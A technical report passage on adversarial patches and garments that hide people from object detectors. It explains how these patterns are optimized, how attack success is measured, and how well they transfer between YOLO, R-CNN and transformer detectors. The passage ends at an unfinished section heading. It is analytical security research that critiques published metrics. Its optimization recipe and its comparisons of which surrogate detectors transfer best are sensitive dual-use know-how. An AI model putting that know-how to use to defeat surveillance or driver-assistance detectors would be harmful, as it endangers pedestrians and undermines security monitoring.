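# Transfer of person-hiding adversarial patterns between detectors

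## How person detectors work and how a pattern can hide someone from them

A person detector is a learned model that draws a box around each person in an image and gives the box a confidence score. Surveillance cameras, driver-assistance systems and crowd monitoring use these models. Since 2019, researchers have been computing images that stop a detector from reporting a person who holds them on a sheet of cardboard or wears them on a shirt. Researchers mostly call these images adversarial patches, but this report uses "pattern" for both hand-held patches and printed garments.

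Researchers compute a pattern against one or a few detectors whose internals they can read. The camera that later films the wearer may run a different detector. Transfer is the effect the pattern still has on that other detector, and its strength depends first on how detectors produce their bounding boxes.

### Candidate boxes and duplicate removal

A detector proposes far more boxes than it reports. A stack of layers called the backbone reduces the image to a coarse grid of numerical features, and the model predicts one or more boxes at each cell of that grid. In YOLOv2, a detector from 2016, the grid is 32 times coarser than the image and each cell has five candidate boxes (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). A square image 640 pixels wide therefore gives a 20 by 20 grid and 2,000 candidates. YOLO26, released in January 2026, produces 8,400 at that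 size, according to documentation from its maker, Ultralytics.

Each YOLOv2 candidate box has coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a class score for each kind of object the model knows, including "person". A candidate's confidence is its objectness score multiplied by its class score. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of filtering these candidates. The software first discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping the most confident box, deleting any others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeating with the next most confident box that remains. Overlap means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.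 It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch.

Duplicate removal also makes a person hard to hide. Suppose that forty candidates cover a pedestrian, the best with a confidence of 0.95 and the next with 0.93. If a pattern drives only the first to zero, the detector still reports the person, because NMS now keeps the second candidate instead of deleting it as a duplicate of the first. The person disappears only when all forty fall below the threshold. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) puts the real number at hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidates, at different positions, sizes and proportions, and argues that this makes detectors much harder to fool than classifiers, which give a single output for the whole image. The pattern also has to suppress these candidates from the torso alone, while the face, hands and legs stay visible. When Wu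 and colleagues plotted YOLOv2's scores across the grid with and without a pattern, the scores over the person's whole position were lower with it.

### Detector families

Detectors differ in where their candidates come from and in how they get rid of duplicates. Four labels recur in the transfer literature.

| Family | Members | Source of the candidates | Duplicate removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | Most YOLO versions, SSD, RetinaNet | One pass predicts boxes and classes together | NMS, with some recent exceptions |
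| Two-stage | Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN | A first network proposes regions, a second stage classifies them | NMS |
| Anchor-free | FCOS; also YOLOv8 | Each grid location predicts a box directly, without preset shapes | NMS |
| Transformer-based | DETR, Deformable DETR, RT-DETR, RF-DETR | A fixed list of queries, each of which yields one box or none | Learned during training |

In a two-stage detector, the first network scores candidates only for general objectness and passes the best on for classification. Mask R-CNN adds a branch that traces each object's outline pixel by pixel. A one-stage detector does not pass candidates between stages. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, a pattern made against a two-stage model lowered general objectness, while one made against a one-stage model lowered the strength of the "person" class. Two patterns designed to hide people may therefore have acted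 on different quantities.

Older detectors adjust preset box shapes, called "anchors", to fit an object, but FCOS does not use them. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains that every location on FCOS's grid predicts the distances to the four sides of the box, along with a "center-ness" score that falls as the location moves away from the middle of the object. Boxes predicted from the edge of a person therefore get less weight when NMS ranks them.

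DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), predicts the whole set of objects at once from a small number of learned queries instead of a grid of candidates. It uses 100 queries on COCO, the public photograph collection used to train most detectors in this field, according to *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one query and every leftover query with "no object", so the model learns not to report anyone twice. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) attributes this learned duplicate removal to the layers through which the queries exchange information, and shows that a simpler assignment by overlap can replace the one-to-one pairing. A pattern aimed at DETR therefore has to work against a hundred queries, each drawing on the entire image, rather than YOLO's thousands of local candidates. The shorter list does not by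 itself make hiding easier, since another query may still detect the person.

These labels can overlap. "One-stage" describes how many steps a detector takes and "anchor-free" describes how it predicts a box, so FCOS and YOLOv8 are both. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists a successor of DETR as two-stage and anchor-free in its overview of targets and calls it transformer-based in the text. Detectors from different families can also share components. The FCOS and the main Faster R-CNN model that Wu and colleagues tested have the same type of backbone, so a transfer result "from Faster R-CNN to FCOS" involves detectors that are more alike than their names suggest.

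"YOLO" ("You Only Look Once") is a series of detectors by different authors with different designs, so a claim that a pattern "works on YOLO" is close to meaningless without the version. Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026), in *YOLO26*, count fourteen versions. Joseph Redmon and co-authors made the first three, and Alexey Bochkovskiy and colleagues made the fourth. The company Ultralytics made YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO26, among others, and a team at Meituan made YOLOv6. YOLOv2 introduced anchors, and YOLOv3 changed the backbone and began to predict at several scales. YOLOv8 predicts boxes without anchors. YOLOv10 introduced training that makes NMS unnecessary, and YOLOv12 built its backbone around attention, the mechanism behind transformers. YOLOv2 and YOLOv12 are both one-stage detectors, but they have different authors, backbones and methods of predicting boxes.

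A detector's version may not tell you whether it uses non-maximum suppression (NMS). YOLO26 has two output heads on one backbone: a dense one that needs NMS and a sparse one that outputs at most 300 boxes and doesn't need it. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents NMS-free output as the native mode, but Ultralytics's documentation now lists the dense head with NMS as the default because it is slightly more accurate. Anyone who tests a pattern on YOLO26 should record which head was running.

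### How a pattern is computed

The work of Thys and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium, is the historical start for person-hiding patterns. Earlier attacks on detectors had gone after stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same color. People vary in clothing, pose, size and skin color, and they turn up against any background. The Leuven group attacked YOLOv2 with full knowledge of the model, and their general recipe has survived in most later work. In outline it is a minimization:

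$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\Big[\,S\big(R_{\theta}(I,P)\big)\Big]$$

Here $I$ is an image with people in it, and $R_\theta$ places the pattern $P$ on each of them with small random changes $\theta$ in size, tilt, brightness and noise. $S$ summarizes the scores the detector gives the resulting image. The detector stays fixed, and only the pattern's pixels change. Because every step from pixel to score is differentiable, software can calculate which small change to each pixel would lower $S$, apply all those changes, and repeat with other images and other random changes $\theta$. This calculation runs backwards through the detector's weights, so the method needs access to them.

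Different groups define $S$ differently. Thys and colleagues used the highest score remaining in the image, so each round lowers the score of whichever candidate currently ranks first. Wu and colleagues summed all candidate scores that were not yet safely low. Both definitions express the requirement that no box over the person may survive.

The formula averages over many images to make the pattern universal, so one pattern can work on many people and scenes. It also averages over $\theta$, which gives the pattern some tolerance for changes in distance, angle and light. The formula includes only one detector, so any effect on a second detector is a by-product unless $S$ includes several, as in an ensemble attack.

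Thys and colleagues added their patterns digitally to pedestrian photographs from the Inria dataset and measured the share of YOLOv2's original person detections that remained. Without a pattern the share was 100 percent, because the detector's own boxes served as the ground truth. A patch of random noise reduced it to 87.14 percent, and the best pattern, which lowered only the objectness score, reduced it to 26.46 percent. A pattern that lowered only the class score left 77.58 percent. Patterns that took class into account tended to resemble other objects. One looked like a teddy bear, which is a class in COCO, the dataset YOLOv2 was trained on. The group pointed out that such a pattern works less well on a model whose training data contain no teddy bears, which makes it an early example of a pattern that depends on a quirk of the model it was made for.

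They also filmed people holding a printed version and judged that it worked quite well if the holder kept it in the right position, but they published no counts for this test. They reported in one sentence, without figures, that the patterns did not transfer well to completely different architectures such as Faster R-CNN.

The surrogate model is the detector that the attacker optimizes the pattern against, and the target model is the detector that the pattern is tested or used on. An attack is white-box if the target's weights were used to make the pattern, and black-box if they were not. Thys's test on YOLOv2 was white-box because the surrogate and target were the same. Wu and colleagues base the distinction on weights rather than architecture, so a copy of YOLOv2 retrained from scratch counts as a black-box target. An attacker who doesn't know the target's detector family knows much less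 than one who lacks only the weights, but "black-box" in an abstract can mean either.

Cao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box attack. A query-based attack sends many images to the target detector and learns from its outputs. A transfer-based attack, the subject of this report, is developed only on surrogate detectors, without querying the target. A universal pattern does not necessarily transfer, since one that hides almost anyone from YOLOv2 may hide almost no one from Faster R-CNN.

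### How a success rate depends on its definition

Four quantities recur in the published results: recall, precision, attack success rate and average precision. Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reported boxes that really are people:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$TP$ counts correct detections, $FN$ missed people and $FP$ false boxes. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the detector misses the person at a fixed confidence threshold. ASR equals one minus recall when both are counted per person over the same people. So Thys's best pattern had an ASR of 73.54 percent, and the noise patch had an ASR of 12.86 percent.

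Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance across a range of confidence thresholds. Lowering the threshold admits more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. AP is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower AP under attack means a stronger attack. However, AP does not show how many people would go unreported at the threshold an operator actually uses. Many papers count a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 0.5, while *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. The second version is stricter, so figures from the two are not directly comparable.

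ASR depends on the confidence threshold. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, which they read off the precision-recall curve for images without the pattern. The live YOLO26 demo on the Ultralytics website shows 0.25. If a pattern lowers the confidence of a person's best box to 0.3, the attack counts as a success at a threshold of 0.4 but a failure at 0.25. Using the same threshold for every model doesn't solve the problem, because a score of 0.4 may not mean the same thing in two detectors. In their physical trials, Wu and colleagues tuned the threshold of each detector except YOLOv2 for its best balance of precision and recall on ordinary images, so that the models were compared as a sensible operator might run them.

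The overlap criterion can matter even more. A box counts as a detection only if it overlaps the true box closely enough, and the tester decides how close is enough. Huang and colleagues tested the same patterns under five criteria, using computer-rendered pedestrians in roadside-camera scenes. The table shows ASR in percent for a plain grey patch and for AdvPatch, later papers' name for the pattern of Thys and colleagues. YOLOv2 was the surrogate.

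| Minimum overlap for a detection | Faster R-CNN, AdvPatch | Faster R-CNN, grey | YOLOv2, AdvPatch | YOLOv2, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.95 | 4.76 | 52.38 | 12.76 |
| 0.3 | 21.33 | 4.76 | 52.38 | 12.76 |
| 0.5 | 25.71 | 5.90 | 52.57 | 13.33 |
| 0.7 | 44.76 | 10.29 | 58.10 | 31.43 |
| 0.9 | 88.95 | 69.90 | 96.76 | 97.52 |

Raising the overlap criterion from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the reported transfer to Faster R-CNN from about a quarter to almost a half, with the same pattern on the same images. At 0.9 the figures are meaningless. A grey patch counts as hiding seven in ten people from Faster R-CNN, and on YOLOv2 it scores slightly higher than the pattern designed to attack YOLOv2. In most of these cases the detector still reports a person but gets the exact outline of the box wrong.

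Such loose or broken boxes are common under attack. Cao and colleagues describe pedestrians whose single box splits into several fragments, none of which overlaps the true box by half. AP then falls because the correct box is missing and because each fragment counts as a false detection, while ASR records a success even though several boxes are still on the person. They argue that a car would still brake for a fragment. Wu and colleagues had earlier dealt with this problem by counting a full success if no box appears, a partial success if a box covers less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. The appropriate definition depends on how a system uses the boxes. Only a full success defeats an intruder alarm that fires on any person box, whereas badly placed boxes may be enough to impair software that follows people from frame to frame.

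Cao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure than the attack success rate (ASR). Their practical attack success rate (PASR) counts a person as hidden only if no reported box touches them. For a pattern that an existing method, T-SEA, had optimized on YOLOv2, ASR on YOLOv3 was 52.28 percent and PASR was 36.16 percent. PASR also counts images, whereas ASR counts people, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to boxes that cover only part of a person. An image with five pedestrians is a success under PASR if one of them is hidden. This leniency can outweigh the stricter rule about overlap. For a T-SEA pattern made on YOLOv3 and tested on Faster R-CNN, PASR was higher than ASR, at 47.77 percent compared with 42.35 percent.

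An attack's measured success also depends on which people are counted. If human annotations are the ground truth, people the detector would have missed anyway count as successful attacks. The Leuven group and Cao and colleagues both avoid this by using the detector's own boxes on unpatterned images as the ground truth, but this treats the detector as perfect before the attack.

### Control patterns and the transfer ratio

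Anything that covers a torso removes evidence that a person is there. A control pattern, which is a grey, random or ordinary image of the same size in the same place, shows how much of a measured effect comes from covering alone. In tests by Wu and colleagues on a Faster R-CNN model, person AP was 82.2 without a patch, 50.0 with a grey patch and 21.5 with the pattern made on YOLOv2. The grey patch alone therefore produced more than half of the total drop.

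Some controls are stricter than others. Random noise left AP at 59.8 on that same model, so the attack looks stronger when compared with noise than with grey. Wu and colleagues also tried a crop from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, because their best pattern resembled it, with blurry figures and umbrellas. The crop did not consistently beat plain grey. In their poster trials, they also held the pattern upside down, a control that keeps every color and shape.

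Subtracting the control makes results on one target easier to read, but targets also differ in how vulnerable they are to any pattern. The transfer ratio corrects for both. It is this reference's own measure and does not come from the literature. Let $p_s$ be a pattern made on the surrogate $s$, $p_t$ one made on the target $t$ itself, and $c$ the control. With success rates:

$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{ASR_t(p_s)-ASR_t(c)}{ASR_t(p_t)-ASR_t(c)}$$

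With average precision, where lower means a stronger attack, the signs turn round:

$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{AP_t(c)-AP_t(p_s)}{AP_t(c)-AP_t(p_t)}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the pattern did no better than the control, and a ratio of 1 means that it did as well as a pattern made for the target. For example, a pattern that Wu and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN lowers YOLOv3's AP from 81.6 to 40.2, but the control, plain grey, already lowers it to 65.6. A pattern computed on YOLOv3 itself lowers it to 17.8. The ratio is therefore (65.6 − 40.2) / (65.6 − 17.8), or 0.53. It would be 0.57 with random noise as the control and 0.50 with the Seurat crop, so the second decimal is not meaningful.

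The ratio is relative, so if a target resists even its own pattern, a ratio near 1 still means that most wearers are detected. It can exceed 1 because the optimization on the target may not have found the best possible pattern. It becomes unstable when the target's own pattern barely beats the control. Ratios computed from AP and ASR are different numbers, even for the same pair of models. The ratio also requires a pattern made on the target by a comparable method, which many papers leave out. The comparison by Huang and colleagues contains no AdvPatch made on Faster R-CNN, so the 25.71 percent in the table above can be compared with a control but not with the result of a pattern made on the target.

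## Tests in software across detector architectures

To test transfer in software, without printing or photographing the pattern, the tester pastes it over each torso in photographs of people, runs several detectors on the altered images and compares the results. With one pattern per detector, the results form a matrix with a row for each surrogate, a column for each target and the white-box cases on the diagonal. Researchers have published such matrices since 2019, but their results differ on how strong transfer is and in which direction it is stronger.

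### Wu and colleagues' matrix

The matrix that Wu and colleagues published in 2019 and presented at ECCV 2020 is now mostly of historical interest, since its newest YOLO is YOLOv3, but it is still one of the few with control patterns for every target. The group used two versions of YOLO and two of Faster R-CNN. Of the Faster R-CNN models, R50-C4 proposes regions from image features at a single resolution, while R50-FPN uses a feature pyramid with several resolutions. All four models had public weights trained on COCO. The table gives the AP for "person", so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

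| Pattern made on | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Grey control | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

Take YOLOv3 as the target. Its own pattern lowers AP from the grey patch's 65.6 to 17.8, a difference of 47.8 points. The YOLOv2 pattern leaves 18.1, so its transfer ratio is (65.6 − 18.1) / 47.8, or 0.99. The R50-C4 pattern leaves 57.6, only 8 points below plain grey, for a ratio of 0.17. Someone wearing the YOLOv2 pattern would lose almost nothing if the camera ran YOLOv3 instead, and someone wearing the R50-C4 pattern would lose most of its effect. The same calculation for every pair gives these ratios:

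| Surrogate | Target R50-C4 | Target R50-FPN | Target YOLOv2 | Target YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| R50-FPN | 1.17 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| YOLOv2 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.99 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 |

The ratios average 0.94 from YOLO to Faster R-CNN and 0.41 in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues noted this asymmetry and concluded that YOLO patterns transfer effectively to Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN patterns are not very effective against YOLO.

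The conclusion that patterns transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN but not the reverse depends heavily on one weak pattern. The R50-C4 pattern does badly even on R50-C4, where the patterns from R50-FPN and YOLOv2 both beat it. The R50-FPN pattern transfers much better. It leaves YOLOv2 at 22.6, close to the 20.0 that the YOLOv3 pattern achieves, even though YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 belong to the same family. The YOLOv2 pattern is the best or within 0.3 points of the best in every column. The matrix therefore fits the claim that some patterns are strong everywhere about as well as it fits the claim that transfer works in only one direction. The comparison is also confounded because the group optimized its Faster R-CNN patterns on images of a different size from the test images but used one size throughout for YOLO.

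Wu and colleagues then tried their patterns on six more detectors: Faster R-CNN with two larger backbones, two Mask R-CNN models, RetinaNet and FCOS. They concluded that every pattern significantly lowered person AP on models it had not been made for. All six have backbones from the ResNet line, as do both Faster R-CNN surrogates, so the result gives little evidence of how well the patterns transfer to a detector with a different kind of backbone. The full matrix also includes retrained copies of the four main models and patterns made on several detectors at once, which later sections cover.

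### Twenty-eight real-time detectors

In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (2024), Bayer, Münch and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB repeated the test on a much larger scale and with newer models. They used the existing method of Thys and colleagues to make ten patterns on each of 28 detectors, then tried all 280 patterns on all 28. The detectors came from YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and the transformer-based RT-DETR. The group used the Inria test set and the COCO test images that contain people, and measured how much each pattern lowered mean average precision (mAP).

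Larger surrogates usually produced patterns that transferred better than those from smaller models of the same family, though YOLOv7-e6e was among the exceptions. The best surrogates were the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models. Patterns made on RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred far less well on both sets of images.

Bayer and colleagues also found that patterns from almost every other family attacked RT-DETR more effectively than patterns made on RT-DETR itself, and the same was true of YOLO-NAS. In both cases the exceptions were patterns from the weak surrogates just named. A pattern that does little to its own surrogate can't be expected to do much elsewhere, so poor transfer from RT-DETR may reflect only poor optimization on that model, rather than a barrier between transformers and other detectors. The group used nearly the same objective for all 28 models,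 suppressing the highest remaining score, and that objective may suit some designs worse than others.

Large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models resisted patterns made for other detector families better than most detectors did, but their small versions did not. RT-DETR was especially resistant to patterns made for YOLOv7 and YOLOv8. The paper gives its pairwise results only as a heatmap and a written description, so readers cannot calculate a transfer ratio for any single pair.

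To compare the patterns themselves, the group also ran all 280 through Inception v3, an image classifier not used to make them, and plotted the resulting features on a two-dimensional map. Patterns from the same family of surrogates tended to land near each other. The clusters farthest from the center came from RT-DETR and YOLOv8-s, whose patterns were also among the weakest. The YOLOv8-s patterns differed somewhat from the whole set in hue and saturation, but their red, green and blue values were distributed similarly, so overall brightness probably does not explain their weakness.

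Bayer and colleagues also ran controls that covered the same area with noise or with plain greys of different brightness. Noise had a negligible effect on Inria images and a much larger one on COCO images. All the detectors appeared to be sensitive to one shade, the grey halfway between black and white. The group suspects that this sensitivity is a side effect of training, because training software commonly fills empty image areas with that grey, but did not test the idea.

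A mid-grey square is a harder control to beat than a lighter or darker one, and using it lowers any transfer ratio that is already below 1. Two papers that both report a "grey control" may have used different shades and so subtracted different amounts. Wu and colleagues searched for the single color that would do the most damage to YOLOv2. The color they found left an AP of 48.5, so it was no more effective than their ordinary grey, which left 48.0.

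### When Faster R-CNN patterns transfer better

In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found an asymmetry opposite to that of Wu and colleagues. Their method is intended to keep a pattern effective when part of it is hidden or distorted. They made patterns on YOLOv2, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, each in a plain version and a repeating version that can cover a garment of any size, and pasted them onto Inria photographs with simulated changes in noise, brightness, contrast and rotation. The figures below are AP, with the detector's own confident boxes on unaltered images as the ground truth, so a value near 100 means the pattern had no effect.

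| Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, from YOLOv2 | 20.06 | 32.09 | 60.41 | 55.00 | 53.70 | 66.13 |
| Plain, from YOLOv5 | 38.56 | 56.16 | 40.32 | 53.68 | 51.45 | 64.72 |
| Plain, from Faster R-CNN | 34.99 | 25.67 | 39.37 | 22.88 | 25.93 | 29.01 |
| Repeating, from YOLOv2 | 24.64 | 27.94 | 52.65 | 39.99 | 51.47 | 45.19 |
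| Repeating, from YOLOv5 | 35.35 | 39.85 | 35.76 | 39.11 | 47.72 | 40.44 |
| Repeating, from Faster R-CNN | 43.92 | 50.53 | 50.27 | 28.76 | 35.34 | 36.68 |

The plain patterns now transfer better from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5 than from the YOLO detectors to Faster R-CNN. YOLOv5 scores 39.37 with the plain Faster R-CNN pattern, slightly below the 40.32 it scores with the pattern made on YOLOv5 itself. Faster R-CNN scores about 54 to 55 with the plain YOLO patterns, compared with 22.88 with its own pattern.

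The repeating versions of the patterns reverse the asymmetry again. A proper transfer ratio needs a control on each target, but the paper reports one only for YOLOv2, where a noise patch left the score at 96.09. As a rough substitute, the whole fall from 100 can be counted as the effect. By that measure, the plain Faster R-CNN pattern has 81 percent of the effect of YOLOv2's own pattern on YOLOv2 and 102 percent of that of YOLOv5's own pattern on YOLOv5, while the plain YOLO patterns have only 58 and 60 percent of the effect of Faster R-CNN's own pattern on Faster R-CNN. For the repeating versions, the shares are 74 and 77 percent from Faster R-CNN to YOLO, and 84 and 85 percent from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. The direction of the asymmetry can't be a fixed property of the two architectures, because it changed while the detectors, the images and the research group stayed the same.

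Cheng and colleagues described the transfer of DePatch as outstanding within the YOLO series and within the R-CNN series. Their figures support this for the R-CNN series but only partly for the YOLO series, since the plain YOLOv2 pattern hurts Faster R-CNN more than it does YOLOv5, and the plain YOLOv5 pattern hurts Faster R-CNN more than it does YOLOv3.

How well a pattern transfers can depend more on the method that produced it than on the pair of detectors. Cheng and colleagues ran the same transfer test on AdvTexture, an earlier repeating pattern for clothing, also made on YOLOv2. It left YOLOv2 at 36.52 but YOLOv3 at 87.98 and YOLOv5 at 90.72, so it lost nearly all of its effect on the later versions. The repeating DePatch pattern, made on the same detector, left YOLOv3 at 27.94. Testing only AdvTexture would therefore have understated how well patterns can transfer from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3.

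The supplement to *DAP*, a paper about patterns that tolerate creases in fabric, also tests a pattern made on Faster R-CNN. With this pattern, Faster R-CNN scored 13.05 percent, apparently measured as mAP, while YOLOv3, its small version YOLOv3-tiny and YOLOv7 scored 42.47, 51.5 and 50.09 percent. The pattern clearly affects the YOLO models, but the table has no control and no patterns made on those models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the possible effect it achieved.

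### AdvSerial's matrix and its conflicting result

Two large sets of cross-detector tests from 2026 support opposite conclusions about transfer between detector families. In one, Huang and colleagues tested their AdvSerial method, which optimizes patterns for clothing seen from elevated roadside cameras. They made patterns using five detectors (YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based Deformable DETR) and tested them on the others. The results are attack success rates, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks.

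Transfer within the YOLO family was strong. The YOLOv5 pattern hid 87.05 percent of people from YOLOv2. Patterns made on YOLO hid 3.81 to 29.90 percent of people from Faster R-CNN and 16.19 to 61.90 percent from Deformable DETR, but patterns made on Deformable DETR hid 74.10 to 74.67 percent from YOLO. Huang and colleagues concluded that transfer between families declines sharply and depends on the direction.

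The lowest of these rates, 3.81 percent for a YOLO pattern, is below the rate for a plain grey patch, which hid 5.90 percent of people from Faster R-CNN in the same paper's comparison of attack methods. The YOLO pattern's transfer ratio would therefore be zero or slightly negative. The strong result for Deformable DETR as a surrogate appears to conflict with the weak RT-DETR patterns of Bayer and colleagues, but these are different transformer-based detectors, and the two groups used different attack methods. It is therefore too broad to say either that transformer patterns transfer or that they do not.

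A more serious problem is that two of the results Huang and colleagues report seem inconsistent. In their comparison of methods, the AdvSerial pattern made on YOLOv2 hid 79.24 percent of people from Faster R-CNN. In their matrix, the highest rate for patterns made on any YOLO and tested on Faster R-CNN is 29.90 percent. The surrogate, target and attack method are the same, so one would expect the same number, or at least a similar one.

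The paper mentions no difference in settings that would explain the gap. The overlap requirement strongly affects success rates, but AdvSerial's rate against Faster R-CNN stays between 76.62 and 92.76 percent at all five overlap levels in the comparison, far above 29.90. The paper gives one confidence threshold, 0.5, for both its digital and physical tests. It describes 3,696 test images per method, but the percentages in the comparison and the ranges given for the matrix all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525. For example, 79.24 percent is 416 of 525, and 29.90 percent is 157 of 525. The paper also reports testing a defense on a set of 525 photographs. This suggests that both results come from test sets of the same size, which makes the gap harder to explain.

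The 79 percent looks like the outlier among the paper's figures. The comparison includes seven earlier patterns, all made on YOLOv2, in the versions their creators released. The table shows the percentage of people each detector missed. For the three newer YOLO models, this is 100 minus the recall given in the paper.

| Pattern, made on YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
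| AdvPatch | 25.71 | 8.00 | 3.35 | 4.57 |
| AdvTshirt | 24.57 | 4.38 | 7.17 | 2.86 |
| NatPatch | 27.43 | 1.71 | 3.03 | 1.71 |
| AdvTexture | 20.38 | 3.05 | 5.36 | 2.86 |
| T-SEA | 22.86 | 4.57 | 2.38 | 5.33 |
| TRDPatch | 28.38 | 5.52 | 2.27 | 4.57 |
| AdvReal | 30.29 | 17.14 | 14.12 | 7.43 |
| AdvSerial | 79.24 | 36.19 | 32.95 | 7.62 |

The seven earlier patterns hide 20 to 30 percent of people from Faster R-CNN. Six of them fall within the matrix's range for YOLO surrogates, and AdvReal, at 30.29 percent, is slightly above it. AdvSerial performs much worse on the newer YOLO models, and on YOLOv12n it is nearly equal to AdvReal, an earlier method from the same group. Until someone explains or reproduces the 79 percent result, an assessor would do better to treat it as unconfirmed and rely on the matrix for transfer between these families.

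Six of the seven earlier patterns leave the newer models YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n with a recall of 92 to 98 percent. AdvReal hides people better, leaving a recall of 82.86 to 92.57 percent. The paper reports no grey control for these models, and misses of 2 to 8 percent could result from covering the torso with anything at all. So patterns made on YOLOv2 transfer better to Faster R-CNN, a different kind of detector, than to later YOLO models.

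The test setup may exaggerate that weakness. Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on clothed 3D figures seen from above, the same setup they used to produce AdvSerial. Most of the older patterns came from methods that paste a flat patch onto a street-level photograph. AdvPatch was made for YOLOv2, but it succeeded against that detector only 52.57 percent of the time in this test, compared with 73.54 percent in Thys and colleagues' own test.

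### TriPatch and the case for strong transfer

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the opposite claim in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. Their method, TriPatch, tries to lower confidence scores, push boxes away from the person and disrupt the removal of duplicate boxes simultaneously. They tested it on seven YOLO models, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9, and on Faster R-CNN, and report strong transfer in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The highest mAP with a pattern in their matrix is 44.25 percent, on a scale where the detector scores 100 without one.

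The matrix has a labeling problem. Its heading puts the surrogates in the columns and the targets in the rows, but the accompanying text has them the other way round. The two readings give opposite asymmetries. For the Inria images they work out as follows, in mAP remaining under attack:

| | YOLO patterns on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN pattern on YOLO models |
|---|---|---|
| If the heading is right | 1.15 to 36.86 | 32.21 to 44.25 |
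| If the text is right | 32.21 to 44.25 | 1.15 to 36.86 |

The text is probably right and the heading wrong. If the heading were right, a pattern made on YOLOv2 would do far more damage to Faster R-CNN, leaving it at 1.15, than the pattern made for Faster R-CNN, which leaves it at 28.40. The YOLOv2 pattern would also hurt every other YOLO model on Inria more than YOLOv2 itself. If the text is right, the same numbers mean only that YOLOv2 is easy to fool and Faster R-CNN is hard to fool. That agrees with the paper's tests of other attacks, where AdvPatch and T-SEA also had their greatest effect on YOLOv2 and their smallest on Faster R-CNN.

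In a second mismatch between the text and the table, Yan and colleagues write that attacks were generally more effective on Inria than on COCO, but 55 of the 64 entries in the matrix show a lower mAP on COCO. The two mismatches don't prove that the measurements are wrong, but they make any single cell too unreliable to quote as evidence for transfer in a particular direction.

The claimed transfer is strong on either reading, so it still conflicts with the results of Huang and colleagues. If the text is right, YOLO patterns remove 56 to 68 points of Faster R-CNN's mAP on Inria, whereas in the AdvSerial matrix Faster R-CNN still detects at least 70 percent of people wearing a YOLO pattern. Part of the gap may be due to covering alone, since Yan and colleagues did not test a grey patch as a control. In tests by Wu and colleagues on COCO images, a grey patch alone reduced Faster R-CNN's person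 AP by about two fifths. This objection is weaker on Inria, where plain covering has little effect. Bayer and colleagues found the effect of noise negligible on those images, and Cheng and colleagues found a loss of about 4 points on YOLOv2.

The difference in metrics is a less promising explanation because it has two opposing effects. TriPatch deliberately displaces boxes, which AP penalizes twice. But AP can also raise the detector's score by counting correct boxes that a confidence threshold of 0.5 would exclude.

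The test scenes probably explain more of the difference. Both groups tested AdvPatch on YOLOv2, the detector it was designed to attack, so transfer plays no part in that comparison. Yan and colleagues report an mAP of 5.66 percent under this attack, so the detector had almost stopped working. In Huang and colleagues' scenes, YOLOv2 still found nearly half of the people. If a pattern's white-box results can differ this much between setups, its transfer results can too. Neither paper includes the other's method, so settling the matter would require running TriPatch and AdvSerial on the same images with the same controls.

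### Camouflage across four YOLO generations

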